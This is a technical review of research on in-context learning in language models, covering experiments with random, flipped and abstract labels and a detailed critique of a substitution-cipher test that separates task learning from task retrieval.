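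Yoo and colleagues also found two reasons why wrong labels can seem to have little effect. First, wrong labels reduced accuracy least on tasks where models did little better than chance even with correct labels, because accuracy had little room to fall. Second, accuracy is less sensitive to wrong labels under the "channel" scoring method, which compares how probable the review is after each label, instead of how probable each label is after the review. Many of the results in the original experiment came from this method.

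A year later, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth measured both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the correct label (*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, 2023). They also tried every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt. In the largest model they tested, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, random labels lowered the probability of the correct label on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the effect was equivalent to multiplying that probability by about 0.6. Accuracy sometimes barely changed while the model became much less certain. Random labels did more harm with longer prompts and larger models, whereas most of the earlier experiments had used 16 demonstrations and models with fewer than 20 billion weights.

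Random labels therefore do some harm, and how much depends on the model, the task and the length of the prompt. They do far more harm if they are all the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight demonstrations that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. None of the models answered more than 12% of these queries correctly. On sentiment, Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, scored 100 points lower with identical labels than with balanced ones. Eight identical labels are reasonable evidence that the task is to give the same answer every time, so this result is compatible with inference from the demonstrations. It also creates a problem for short tests, because three labels drawn at random from two options have a one in four chance of all being the same.

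In another version, Liu labeled the demonstrations with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", in no pattern, so there was no rule to learn. The models still put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This fits the earlier finding that demonstrations show a model which answers are possible.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent rule that a model can learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the original labels, so accuracy below 50% meant a model was following the flipped ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing every one of its original answers would have given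 9.7%. Small models changed little, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. The researchers concluded that only large models can override what they learned in pre-training.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) gives an explanation of the same pattern that is less favorable to large models. In its theory, small models emphasize the most important features of the data while large models cover more features, so misleading labels affect large models more.

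Instruction tuning made models follow flipped labels less. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions. Measured against the original labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no instruction-tuned version went clearly below chance. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), researchers restored the ability to follow flipped labels by training models on demonstrations whose labels were arbitrary symbols. The training used no flipped labels, so the models seem to have learned more generally to take a label's meaning from the prompt.

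Kossen and colleagues disputed both parts of the conclusion about size. In their tests, smaller models also moved towards the flipped labels, and larger ones did not completely override their priors. Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above chance, but the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and this gap stopped shrinking before the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. The two sets of results are more similar than the conclusions suggest, since text-davinci-002 did not fully reverse its answers either.

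Recent results on small models conflict, partly because researchers measure different things. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reported that they could not flip their labels. But this claim rests on a count of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the count would be zero for any model. The paper's more useful figures show that, with eight flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gave the flipped answer to 52.6% of the SST-2 sentences. One demonstration lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40, so a longer prompt might have made it give the flipped answer more often. Each prompt also instructed the model to classify sentiment in the ordinary way, which favored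 the true labels over the flipped ones.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion about seven models of about a billion weights each. They scored answers against the flipped labels, and every model did better with flipped demonstrations than with none. However, a model that follows its prior starts below chance on this measure, so some of the gain may come from moving towards random guessing. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, also report that models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights can show the flipped-label behaviour that the 2023 experiments found only in large ones. Results also depend on the task. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" exchanged. Demonstrations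 alone worked badly, and fine-tuning worked much better.

The clearest evidence on larger recent models comes from a numerical task in *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper gave five models examples that contradicted the names of the variables. For instance, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does, but the examples swapped their roles. The paper then calculated the weight of the names relative to the examples in each prediction. A weight of 0 means that the names had no effect, and a weight of 1 means that the model ignored the examples.

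With five examples, the weight ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 in between. It also varied by subject. On a formula for soil strength, predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. With 20 examples, the weight fell towards zero as Ma and colleagues made more of the examples contradictory. In four of the five models, the decline was close to that expected from Bayesian updating. These models can therefore overcome a prior, but some need far more examples than others.

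*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a similar effect with images. Demonstrations helped Qwen3-VL models answer correctly when an image conflicted with what the models had learned in training. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations.

### Abstract labels

With flipped labels, a model has to both learn a mapping and overcome a prior. Abstract labels, such as A and B, remove most of this conflict. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned abstract labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones, and that it made no difference which letter stood for "positive".

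Pan and colleagues combined abstract and random labels in one experiment to measure learning and retrieval separately. They used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models came from three families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion), the last two from Meta. Each model took the tests under three conditions:

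- GOLD used ordinary prompts with correct labels, so that both retrieval and learning could help.
- RANDOM used the same prompts but drew each demonstration's label at random, to measure retrieval alone.
- ABSTRACT replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any wording that described the task, to measure learning.

The researchers found that models had prior associations even with numbers, and tended to treat 0 as negative. They therefore randomly reassigned the labels for every prompt, so that 0 stood for "negative" in some prompts and "positive" in others. A model could then beat chance on average only by using the input-label pairs in the prompt.

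Accuracy in the RANDOM condition stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 32. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. In the ABSTRACT condition, extra demonstrations helped small models little but raised the accuracy of large models steeply. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with correct labels. The largest LLaMA model was not, though it was still improving. Models improved more slowly at judging whether one sentence follows from another than at classifying sentiment, presumably because that judgement is harder.

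Pan and colleagues concluded that even small models can retrieve tasks, and that learning appears with scale. Accuracy rises with model size when the labels are abstract, which is good evidence that larger models make more use of the pairs. The flat accuracy with random labels is harder to interpret. If larger models follow the pairs more closely, random pairs should also mislead them more, as Kossen and colleagues later observed. A larger model could therefore be better at recognising tasks but score no higher, because the random labels offset the gain.

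The same two conditions can also be used to track the abilities during pre-training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 11 models whose developers had released checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. They measured accuracy with random and abstract labels at 17 checkpoints in each run. They counted it as competition between learning and retrieval if one accuracy rose by more than a point between two checkpoints while the other fell by more than a point. They defined the intensity of the competition as the loss divided by the gain. For example, if accuracy with abstract labels rises by 4 points while accuracy with random labels falls by 2, the intensity is 0.5.

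All eight models in the first comparison showed some competition, and in some it occurred more than half the time. Competition was less intense in larger models of the Pythia family, which differ only in size. Models with less competition tended to be more accurate on correct labels at the end of training (correlation −0.59).

This is weak evidence that the abilities compete. Two accuracies that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions about half the time. Even if the correlation covered all 11 models, it would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also combined the checkpoint that did best with random labels and the one that did best with abstract labels. Two small models combined this way outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights. This is consistent with the checkpoints having different strengths, but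 combining two models often helps anyway.

### What readable inputs give away

All these tests leave the inputs readable, which seriously weakens the claim that abstract labels measure the learning of a new task. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a model can still judge each review when the labels are arbitrary, and the reviews themselves suggest sorting them by sentiment. With two classes there are only two ways to assign 0 and 1, so the model needs only one bit of information from the demonstrations, and one correct demonstration can supply it. Six classes allow 720 assignments, but the model still only has to learn new names for groups it may already be able to tell apart.

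In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that success with abstract labels is a form of retrieval. On their account, the model classifies the query by a rule it already has, finds a demonstration from the same class, and copies that demonstration's label.

They tested this by training small transformers on an artificial version of the task. In each prompt, a hidden linear rule sorted the inputs into classes, and a number called the shift determined which token labeled each class. Transformers trained on a wider range of shifts did better on labels absent from training. When the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, the wider training no longer helped, even though the label tokens appeared in the prompt.

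Wang and colleagues also tested a pre-trained language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They used a random linear rule to assign one of ten labels to each word vector, the list of numbers by which the model represents a word. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model did far better when the same ten vector-label pairs recurred throughout the prompt, so that it only had to find an earlier copy of the query and repeat its label.

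The low score may partly reflect the difficulty of the rule. Each word vector in this model has 4,096 coordinates, so it takes a great many examples to determine a random rule over them. The researchers answer that a small transformer learned the task when they trained it for that purpose. But that transformer had a whole training run to adapt to such rules, while Llama had only one prompt.

Their experiment with ordinary sentences is closer to the film prompt. The model could sort each sentence by sentiment, type or location, and the labels were meaningless strings such as "RqF". With more demonstrations, the model more often used whichever criterion the labels followed. It needed the demonstrations to find the criterion, but it was choosing among distinctions it could already make.

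There is also evidence of this process inside language models. Gao and Gao tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on prompts with labels such as "foo" and "bar". The models associated each label with the class of the sentence before it, identified the query's class, and copied the label that went with that class. Gao and Gao call this learning, because nothing in pre-training could have taught a model that "foo" means a pleasant evening. Wang and colleagues call much the same process retrieval, because the model could already tell a pleasant evening from a bad one. The two descriptions are compatible, because the model is learning a new name for a distinction it could already make.

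A defender of label tests can reply that attaching a new name to an old distinction is still learning, and that a model cannot do it without using the pairs. Many practical tasks require this, such as sorting complaints into a company's own numbered categories. The best reply is a label test in which the inputs do not reveal the answer. Kossen and colleagues built one from private messages between two of them, and asked models to identify who had written each message. All but one of the models did better than chance. The LLaMA-2 models improved with more demonstrations, and larger ones did better.

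Those messages could not have been in any training corpus. A model may know in general how people's writing differs, but it could learn only from the demonstrations how these two people write and which label belongs to each. Success on this test is therefore much stronger evidence of learning than success with "foo" and "bar". The test is difficult to repeat, though, because later models can train on the messages once they are public. A substitution cipher instead makes familiar inputs unfamiliar, and researchers can draw a new key for every prompt.

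## How the substitution-cipher test is built

Fang and colleagues start from an ordinary few-shot prompt and rewrite its inputs in a substitution cipher, leaving the labels in plain English. They also make a control version in which the replacements follow no key, and compare a model's accuracy on the two. They change the inputs because readable inputs may still let a model retrieve the task when the labels are abstract. Their method, ICL CIPHERS, works with almost any existing dataset because it changes only the wording of the inputs.

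### The key and the shuffle rate

Let V be the model's vocabulary. A cipher is a function c: V → V that gives each token t a surrogate token c(t). A token may be its own surrogate, in which case the cipher leaves it alone. The set of ciphered tokens, S, contains all the others, and the shuffle rate, r, is their share of the vocabulary:

```
S = {t in V : c(t) ≠ t}
r = |S| / |V|
```

At a shuffle rate of 0.5, the set S contains about 64,000 of Llama 3.1's 128,000 tokens, and each has a different token as its surrogate. The surrogates also come from S, so a bijective cipher rearranges the tokens in S among themselves and leaves the rest of the vocabulary unchanged.

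The shuffle rate r is the share of the vocabulary that is ciphered, so its effect varies from text to text. If S is chosen at random, a review with 20 different tokens contains on average ten ciphered ones when r is 0.5 and two when r is 0.1. When r is 0.1, about 12% of such reviews (0.9 to the power of 20) contain no ciphered tokens, so the cipher leaves them unchanged.

Fang and colleagues used intermediate rates, from 0.1 to 0.6, in their main comparison. At a rate near 0, there is hardly any key to learn. At a rate near 1, almost none of the text is readable, and they expected the task to be nearly impossible under either cipher.

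### Two reviews in both ciphers

The paper illustrates the cipher with a key that replaces "love" with "today" and "school" with "apple". Suppose that this key also replaces "today" with "school" and "apple" with "love", and that S contains only these four words. Two short reviews then look like this:

| Label | Original | Bijective cipher | Non-bijective cipher (one possible draw) |
|---|---|---|---|
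| positive | I love this school film. | I today this apple film. | I apple this love film. |
| negative | I love school, not this film. | I today apple, not this film. | I school apple, not this film. |

Under the bijective cipher, "today" stands for "love" and "apple" stands for "school" in both reviews. The query would use the same key.

The non-bijective cipher replaces each occurrence of a ciphered token with a fresh random draw from S. Here "love" becomes "apple" in the first review and "school" in the second, where "apple" stands for "school". Working out what "apple" means in one review therefore doesn't help with the other. The labels, the unciphered words and the positions of the replaced words are the same under both ciphers.

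When S has only four tokens, two occurrences of "love" get the same surrogate by chance a quarter of the time, but with 64,000 tokens this almost never happens.

Fang and colleagues define the random replacement only for the demonstration inputs. A fair comparison requires applying it to the query as well, because a query in plain English would be easier to classify than one in cipher.

### Why a consistent key preserves the task

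Let h be the function that gives each original input x its correct label. For the first review above, h gives "positive". Applied directly to the ciphered text x', h can go wrong, because it takes "today" to mean today. But a bijective key has an inverse, c⁻¹, which turns "today" back into "love". One can therefore define a new function that first undoes the cipher, token by token, and then applies h:

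```
g(x') = h(c⁻¹(x')) = h(x)
```

This function gives every ciphered input the same label that h gives the original. The ciphered task is therefore as well defined as the original, and a model could in principle learn it from enough demonstrations.

With random replacement, no such function exists. If "love" and "hate" are both ciphered tokens, "I love it" and "I hate it" each become "I apple it" with probability 1/|S|. A function can give "I apple it" only one label, so it must mislabel one of the two reviews. Fang and colleagues say more formally that the mapping has no inverse. More demonstrations don't help, because the random draws in the query are independent of those in the demonstrations.

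A model can still beat chance under the non-bijective cipher by using the words the cipher leaves unchanged. If the review also called the cast wonderful, and "wonderful" was not in S, a model could answer "positive" without knowing what "apple" replaced.

### A ciphered review from the paper

In a real prompt, the surrogates come from the model's whole vocabulary. In one of the paper's examples, which uses the Qwen2.5 model and a shuffle rate of 0.6, a fragment of a film review becomes "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody". The cipher changed seven of the ten words. The original fragment is about something going back to the tailor for major alterations, and its label is "negative".

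The next demonstration and the query use the same key. "To" becomes "Swift" in all three texts, and "major" becomes "Venezuela" in the first demonstration and the query. The query is a hopeful remark about a director's career, where the words "hope", "career" and "filmmaker" are still readable.

The key replaces tokens, which are sometimes only parts of words. The director's name, "nolan" in lower case, appears as "implementedolan" because the key replaces the token "n" with "implemented" and leaves "olan" unchanged. In the second demonstration, "implemented" also replaces the "n" of "n't".

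### How the key chooses surrogates

Fang and colleagues restrict which tokens can replace each other, first by frequency. Models tend to do better with tokens that are common in their training data, as Razeghi and colleagues found with numbers. If a cipher replaced common words with rare ones, accuracy could fall just because the replacements were rare. Fang and colleagues therefore divided the vocabulary into ten groups of tokens with similar frequency and shuffled tokens only within each group. They counted tokens in Wikipedia because the training data of most models is not available, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper.

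They call this Zipfian shuffling, after Zipf's law. *Zipf's law revisited* (Linders and Louwerse, 2022) describes the law as an inverse relation between a word's frequency and its frequency rank. In its simplest form, the hundredth most common word occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one.

This makes the matching rough for very common words. If the ten groups are equal in size, the top group in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 12,800 members, and the most common member appears about 12,800 times as often as the least common. A word as common as "to" can therefore become "Swift". By the same calculation, about four fifths of the tokens in an ordinary text belong to this top group.

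The paper's formula for the non-bijective cipher has no such restriction. It draws surrogates uniformly from all of S, where most tokens are rare, so the two ciphers will differ in how common their surrogates are. Anyone rebuilding the test has to decide whether to draw from the matching frequency group instead.

The second restriction is that Fang and colleagues shuffle tokens that begin with a space separately from tokens that don't. If the key replaced a token that begins with a space with one that doesn't, "great film" could become "greatcast", and the model would have to handle missing spaces as well as the cipher. Because of the separate shuffles, the same word can have two entries in the key. In the second demonstration of the Qwen2.5 example, "is" stays the same at the start of the text, where it has no space in front, but becomes "Sr" later in the sentence, as it does in the query.

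The cipher leaves some tokens unchanged. Fang and colleagues preserved punctuation marks and the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends, so as not to disrupt the models' basic functions. For Llama 3.1, they protected the first 256 entries in the vocabulary and 257 at the end, less than half a percent of the total. They also kept the underline that marks the blank in fill-in-the-blank questions.

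This protects only particular tokens, so some punctuation still changes. The film reviews have a space before each full stop, and a full stop with a space in front is a different token from one without. In the Qwen2.5 example, that token became "Confederate".

### How the prompt is put together

If the researchers picked demonstrations at random, many of the ciphered tokens in a query might appear nowhere else in the prompt, and the model would have no evidence about what they stood for. Fang and colleagues therefore use priority sampling, which favours demonstrations that contain the query's ciphered tokens. Let n be the number of demonstrations and m the number of different ciphered tokens in the query:

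- If m equals n, they choose one demonstration for each ciphered token.
- If m is smaller than n, they choose one demonstration for each ciphered token and the remaining n − m at random.
- If m is larger than n, they pick n of the ciphered tokens at random and choose one demonstration for each.

The query in the Qwen2.5 example has 11 different ciphered tokens, if each replaced word is a single token. In a 20-shot prompt, 11 demonstrations would each contain one of these tokens and the other nine would be random. In a 5-shot prompt, only five of the tokens would be sure to appear in a demonstration. A common word such as "to" will appear often anyway, but a rare one such as "embark" may appear only once before the query. Fang and colleagues used priority sampling in their main experiments because choosing all the demonstrations at random gave similar trends but less stable results.

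Fang and colleagues don't explain why their prompts contain no instructions. They probably wanted to keep the wording from revealing the task, which is also why Pan and colleagues used abstract labels. The labels "positive" and "negative" still give a strong hint.

### Models, datasets and chance levels

The main comparison used 20 demonstrations and four base models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (7 billion), OLMo (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Fang and colleagues added the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to study the effect of size, and the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-weight model to study that of further training. They also varied the number of demonstrations from 5 to 50 and averaged results over three runs.

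They used four datasets, each with its own shuffle rate in the main comparison:

| Dataset | Task | Chance level | Test items | Shuffle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Label a sentence or fragment from a film review positive or negative | 50% | 872 | 0.5 |
| Amazon | Label a review of a beauty product positive or negative | 50% | 500 or 1,000 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the right continuation of a text from four | 25% | 1,000 | 0.3 |
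| WinoGrande | Choose which of two options fills a blank | 50% | 1,267 | 0.1 |

A score of 40% is well above chance on HellaSwag but below chance on the other three. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that the two SST-2 labels make up 49.1% and 50.9% of the test items, so a model that always gave the more common label would score about 51%. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that the WinoGrande items are also balanced.

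For Amazon, Fang and colleagues counted four- and five-star reviews as positive and one- and two-star reviews as negative, and left out three-star reviews. Their description doesn't make clear whether they used 500 test reviews in total or 500 of each kind. The 50% chance level depends on the two kinds being equally common. The demonstrations came from a separate pool of 144,000 reviews. For the other datasets, they drew demonstrations from the training set and test items from the validation set, because the official test labels are not public.

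The paper's description of HellaSwag contains an error that could confuse anyone repeating the experiment. It lists 444 positive and 428 negative test examples, but HellaSwag has no positive or negative labels. These counts match the split in SST-2. The paper then gives the sample as 1,000 random items, which is presumably correct.

HellaSwag and WinoGrande require more than judging sentiment. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built *HellaSwag* from descriptions of everyday events. They had a language model write false endings and kept those that other models could not easily distinguish from the real one. People choose the real ending more than 95% of the time. A typical item in *WinoGrande* (2019) mentions two people or things and leaves a blank for one of them. For example, if Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, the model must choose which of them gets the easier cases.

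In these two datasets, the cipher applies to both the question and the options, and the model answers with the number of an option. As a side effect, a word that appears in both places still matches under the bijective cipher. In one WinoGrande example, "home" becomes "ferry" in both the question and the first option. The non-bijective cipher would almost certainly replace the two occurrences with different words.

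### The cipher gap and the argument from it

Fang and colleagues measure learning by the difference between two accuracies, here called the cipher gap:

```
cipher gap = accuracy under the bijective cipher − accuracy under the non-bijective cipher
```

If a model answered 70% of the queries correctly under the bijective cipher and 64% under the non-bijective one, the gap would be 6 points. The 70% alone would not be evidence of learning, because the model might have reached it by retrieving the task from the labels and the unciphered words. The non-bijective condition is meant to measure how well the model does using only those labels and words.

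The inference from the gap to task learning can be set out in five steps:

1. The key is random, so the model almost certainly did not meet it in pre-training and can't retrieve it.
2. Under the bijective cipher, the original task is still recoverable, and the demonstrations contain evidence about the key.
3. Under the non-bijective cipher, there is no key to learn, so any success comes from retrieval, helped by the unciphered tokens.
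4. The two conditions cipher the same tokens and differ only in how they choose the surrogates, so retrieval should help equally in both.
5. Therefore, if the model is more accurate under the bijective cipher, the difference comes from learning in the prompt, and its size is a practical measure of task learning.

The second half of step 4 is implicit in the paper, but the conclusion depends on it.

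Fang and colleagues accept that a model might produce a gap without deciphering the text. To classify reviews, it may only need to notice that "today" tends to appear in favourable ones, without knowing that it stands for "love". They also accept that learning and retrieval may never be perfectly separable, since learning anything from a prompt requires some knowledge from pre-training, such as an understanding of language. Their evidence for learning is that the gap is consistently positive. They treat its size as secondary, because the cipher makes every task harder and so leaves less room for improvement.

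## What the cipher test found

Models were usually a little more accurate when the cipher followed a consistent key. With 20 demonstrations, the cipher gap averaged 3.3 points across the four base models and four datasets, but individual gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 9.5 points. Every model showed a gap on the two review datasets. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the gap was mostly small, and some models showed none.

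### Accuracy with 20 demonstrations

Each cell gives a model's accuracy (%) under the non-bijective cipher, then under the bijective one, with the cipher gap in brackets.

| Dataset (chance level) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 (+4.8) | 69.0 → 73.5 (+4.5) | 67.7 → 72.7 (+5.0) | 70.5 → 74.2 (+3.7) |
| Amazon (50%) | 64.7 → 72.3 (+7.6) | 72.6 → 77.9 (+5.3) | 77.2 → 80.2 (+3.0) | 80.8 → 85.0 (+4.2) |
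| HellaSwag (25%) | 29.7 → 31.9 (+2.2) | 52.8 → 62.3 (+9.5) | 25.9 → 26.1 (+0.2) | 37.1 → 36.6 (−0.5) |
| WinoGrande (50%) | 53.7 → 55.5 (+1.8) | 61.3 → 62.5 (+1.2) | 53.4 → 53.1 (−0.3) | 63.5 → 63.5 (0.0) |

Fang and colleagues tested six models on four datasets, and the gap is positive in 21 of the 24 combinations. The six include the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and the instruction-tuned 8-billion-weight one. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it describes the gap as small but "consistent across the board." Gemma 2 on HellaSwag and OLMo on WinoGrande did slightly worse with a consistent key, as the researchers acknowledge in the body of the paper, and Gemma 2 on WinoGrande did equally well with either cipher.

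The largest gap was 9.5 points, for Qwen2.5 on HellaSwag, where the other three models' gaps averaged only 0.6 points. HellaSwag also gives models a clue that has little to do with the demonstrations, because words shared by the question and an option still match when the key is consistent. Qwen2.5 may have used these matches better than the other models did, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

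Models also did well on the reviews when there was no key to learn. Under the non-bijective cipher, accuracy on Amazon averaged 24 points above chance, and the consistent key added only 5 more. On SST-2, the figures were 16 and 4.5. Models could do this because the cipher left some useful words readable. For example, one Amazon reviewer tried a product and wrote that it "didn't really work". The ciphered version ends in "didnPervers Tehran workil", but "tried", "didn" and "work" are still readable, which is enough for a good guess that the review is negative.

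### How certain the gaps are

Fang and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the gaps could be due to chance. In its usual form, this test compares the number of queries that a model answers correctly only under one cipher with the number it answers correctly only under the other. The researchers counted a gap as significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when the cipher has no effect, was at most 0.05. All 13 positive gaps in the table are significant except that of Qwen2.5 on WinoGrande.

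However, some of the p-values cannot be right if the test compared correct answers. OLMo's gap on HellaSwag is 0.2 points, with a reported p-value of 0.000. Three runs of 1,000 questions give 3,000 answers under each cipher, so 0.2 points is about six answers, or at most eight allowing for rounding. Even if no other answers changed, the p-value would be at least about 0.005. The p-values also vary oddly for gaps of similar size. For Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, the p-value is 0.627 for a gap of 2.0 points with 10 demonstrations, but 0.000 for a gap of 2.2 points with 20.

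One possible explanation is that the test compared which answers a model gave under the two ciphers, not how many were correct. The researchers describe their null hypothesis as the cipher having no effect on "the prediction results", which could mean the answers or their accuracy. If the test compared answers, a model that chose the first option more often under one cipher could produce a significant result with almost no change in accuracy.

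If all the answers in the three runs were independent, the standard error of a gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be about 1.2 points on HellaSwag and WinoGrande and similar on the reviews. A gap of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. All eight gaps on the reviews are larger than that, and so is Qwen2.5's gap on HellaSwag. The other seven gaps in the table are too small to distinguish from zero individually.

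The evidence of consistency is better within the Llama family, which the researchers tested with six different numbers of demonstrations. The next table gives the cipher gap in points for each number.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 model | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8B base | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| SST-2 | 8B instruction-tuned | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
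| SST-2 | 70B base | 4.1 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 8B base | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Amazon | 8B instruction-tuned | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Amazon | 70B base | 3.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| HellaSwag | 8B base | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 8B instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
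| HellaSwag | 70B base | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 8B base | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | 8B instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| WinoGrande | 70B base | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

All 72 gaps for Llama 3.1 are positive. They aren't independent, because the models are closely related and the test items recur, but it is very unlikely that so many would be positive if a consistent key made no difference. The effect is therefore real for Llama 3.1, even on WinoGrande, where most of the gaps are tiny. The two negative gaps and the zero came from OLMo and Gemma 2, which the researchers tested only with 20 demonstrations, so it isn't clear whether those models benefit from a consistent key on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

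### Scores near chance and accuracy lost to the cipher

Several of the smallest gaps come from models that could barely do the task under either cipher. OLMo scored about 26% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. It scored about 53% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.7% and 55.5% there under the two ciphers. A model that can't do a task in plain English won't do better in a cipher, even if it can learn the key.

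The cipher probably isn't the main cause of the low WinoGrande scores. At a shuffle rate of 0.1, it leaves most of each sentence readable, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 70.1% on the same task with random replacements. The smaller models may have had trouble with the puzzles or with answering with an option's number. Their accuracy on the unciphered puzzles would settle this, but Fang and colleagues do not report it.

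The unciphered scores would also show how much of the damage a consistent key repairs:

```
share recovered = (bijective − non-bijective) / (unciphered − non-bijective)
```

The researchers plot Llama 3.1 8B's unciphered accuracy on the two sets of reviews as the point where the shuffle rate is zero, but they give no figures for it. Because it can't exceed 100%, the minimum share of lost accuracy that the key recovered can still be calculated. On Amazon with 20 demonstrations, the key recovered 7.6 points of a loss of at most 35.3, or at least 22%. With 50 demonstrations, it recovered at least 37%. If unciphered accuracy were 95%, which is plausible for this task, the shares would be 25% and 45%. On SST-2 with 20 demonstrations, the minimum is 12%.

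These shares are easier to compare across models than the raw gaps. On Amazon, the gap is 4.2 points for Gemma 2 and 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but Gemma 2 had less accuracy to regain because it already scored 80.8% under the non-bijective cipher. The lower limit on the share is 22% for both models.

### More demonstrations

A model that learns the key from the demonstrations should benefit from more of them. The clearest example is Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon, where the gap grew at every step, from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with 50.

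Accuracy under the bijective cipher rose by 14.8 points over that range, from 67.8% to 82.6%. It also rose by 9.4 points under the non-bijective cipher, from 63.1% to 72.5%, although that cipher has no key to learn. The extra demonstrations must therefore have helped in other ways too, perhaps by making the task clearer or by showing which readable words go with which label. Only the 5.4-point difference between the two gains can reflect better use of the key.

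Fang and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with more demonstrations and then levels off, especially on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Their figures only partly support this. On SST-2, the 8B base model's gap grew from 2.6 to 6.5 points, but unevenly, and it was only 2.8 with 25 demonstrations. The same model's gap stayed between 0.5 and 1.8 points on WinoGrande and fell from 2.5 to 0.8 on HellaSwag, so neither dataset shows the widening they describe.

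The steady growth on Amazon also does not appear in the other two Llama models. Between 5 and 50 demonstrations, the gap went from 5.3 to 5.6 points in the instruction-tuned model and from 3.4 to 3.7 in the 70B model. The increase from 4.7 to 10.1 therefore comes from one model on one dataset, as does the average gain of 7.1 points that the researchers quote in their introduction. No other row in the table averages more than 4.3.

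### Larger and instruction-tuned models

The 70B model was more accurate than the 8B model under both ciphers, but the gap between its scores on the two ciphers was no larger. Averaged over all datasets and numbers of demonstrations, the gap was 3.1 points for the 70B model and 3.4 for the 8B. On WinoGrande with 20 demonstrations, the larger model led by 16.4 points with random replacements and 15.9 with a consistent key. Its advantage therefore seems to come from better knowledge of the task or better use of the readable words.

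This differs from Pan and colleagues' result with abstract labels, where larger models improved much more than smaller ones as the number of demonstrations grew. The two results may not conflict, because attaching a new label to a familiar class is much easier than working out thousands of surrogates. The cipher result also comes from only two model sizes in one family.

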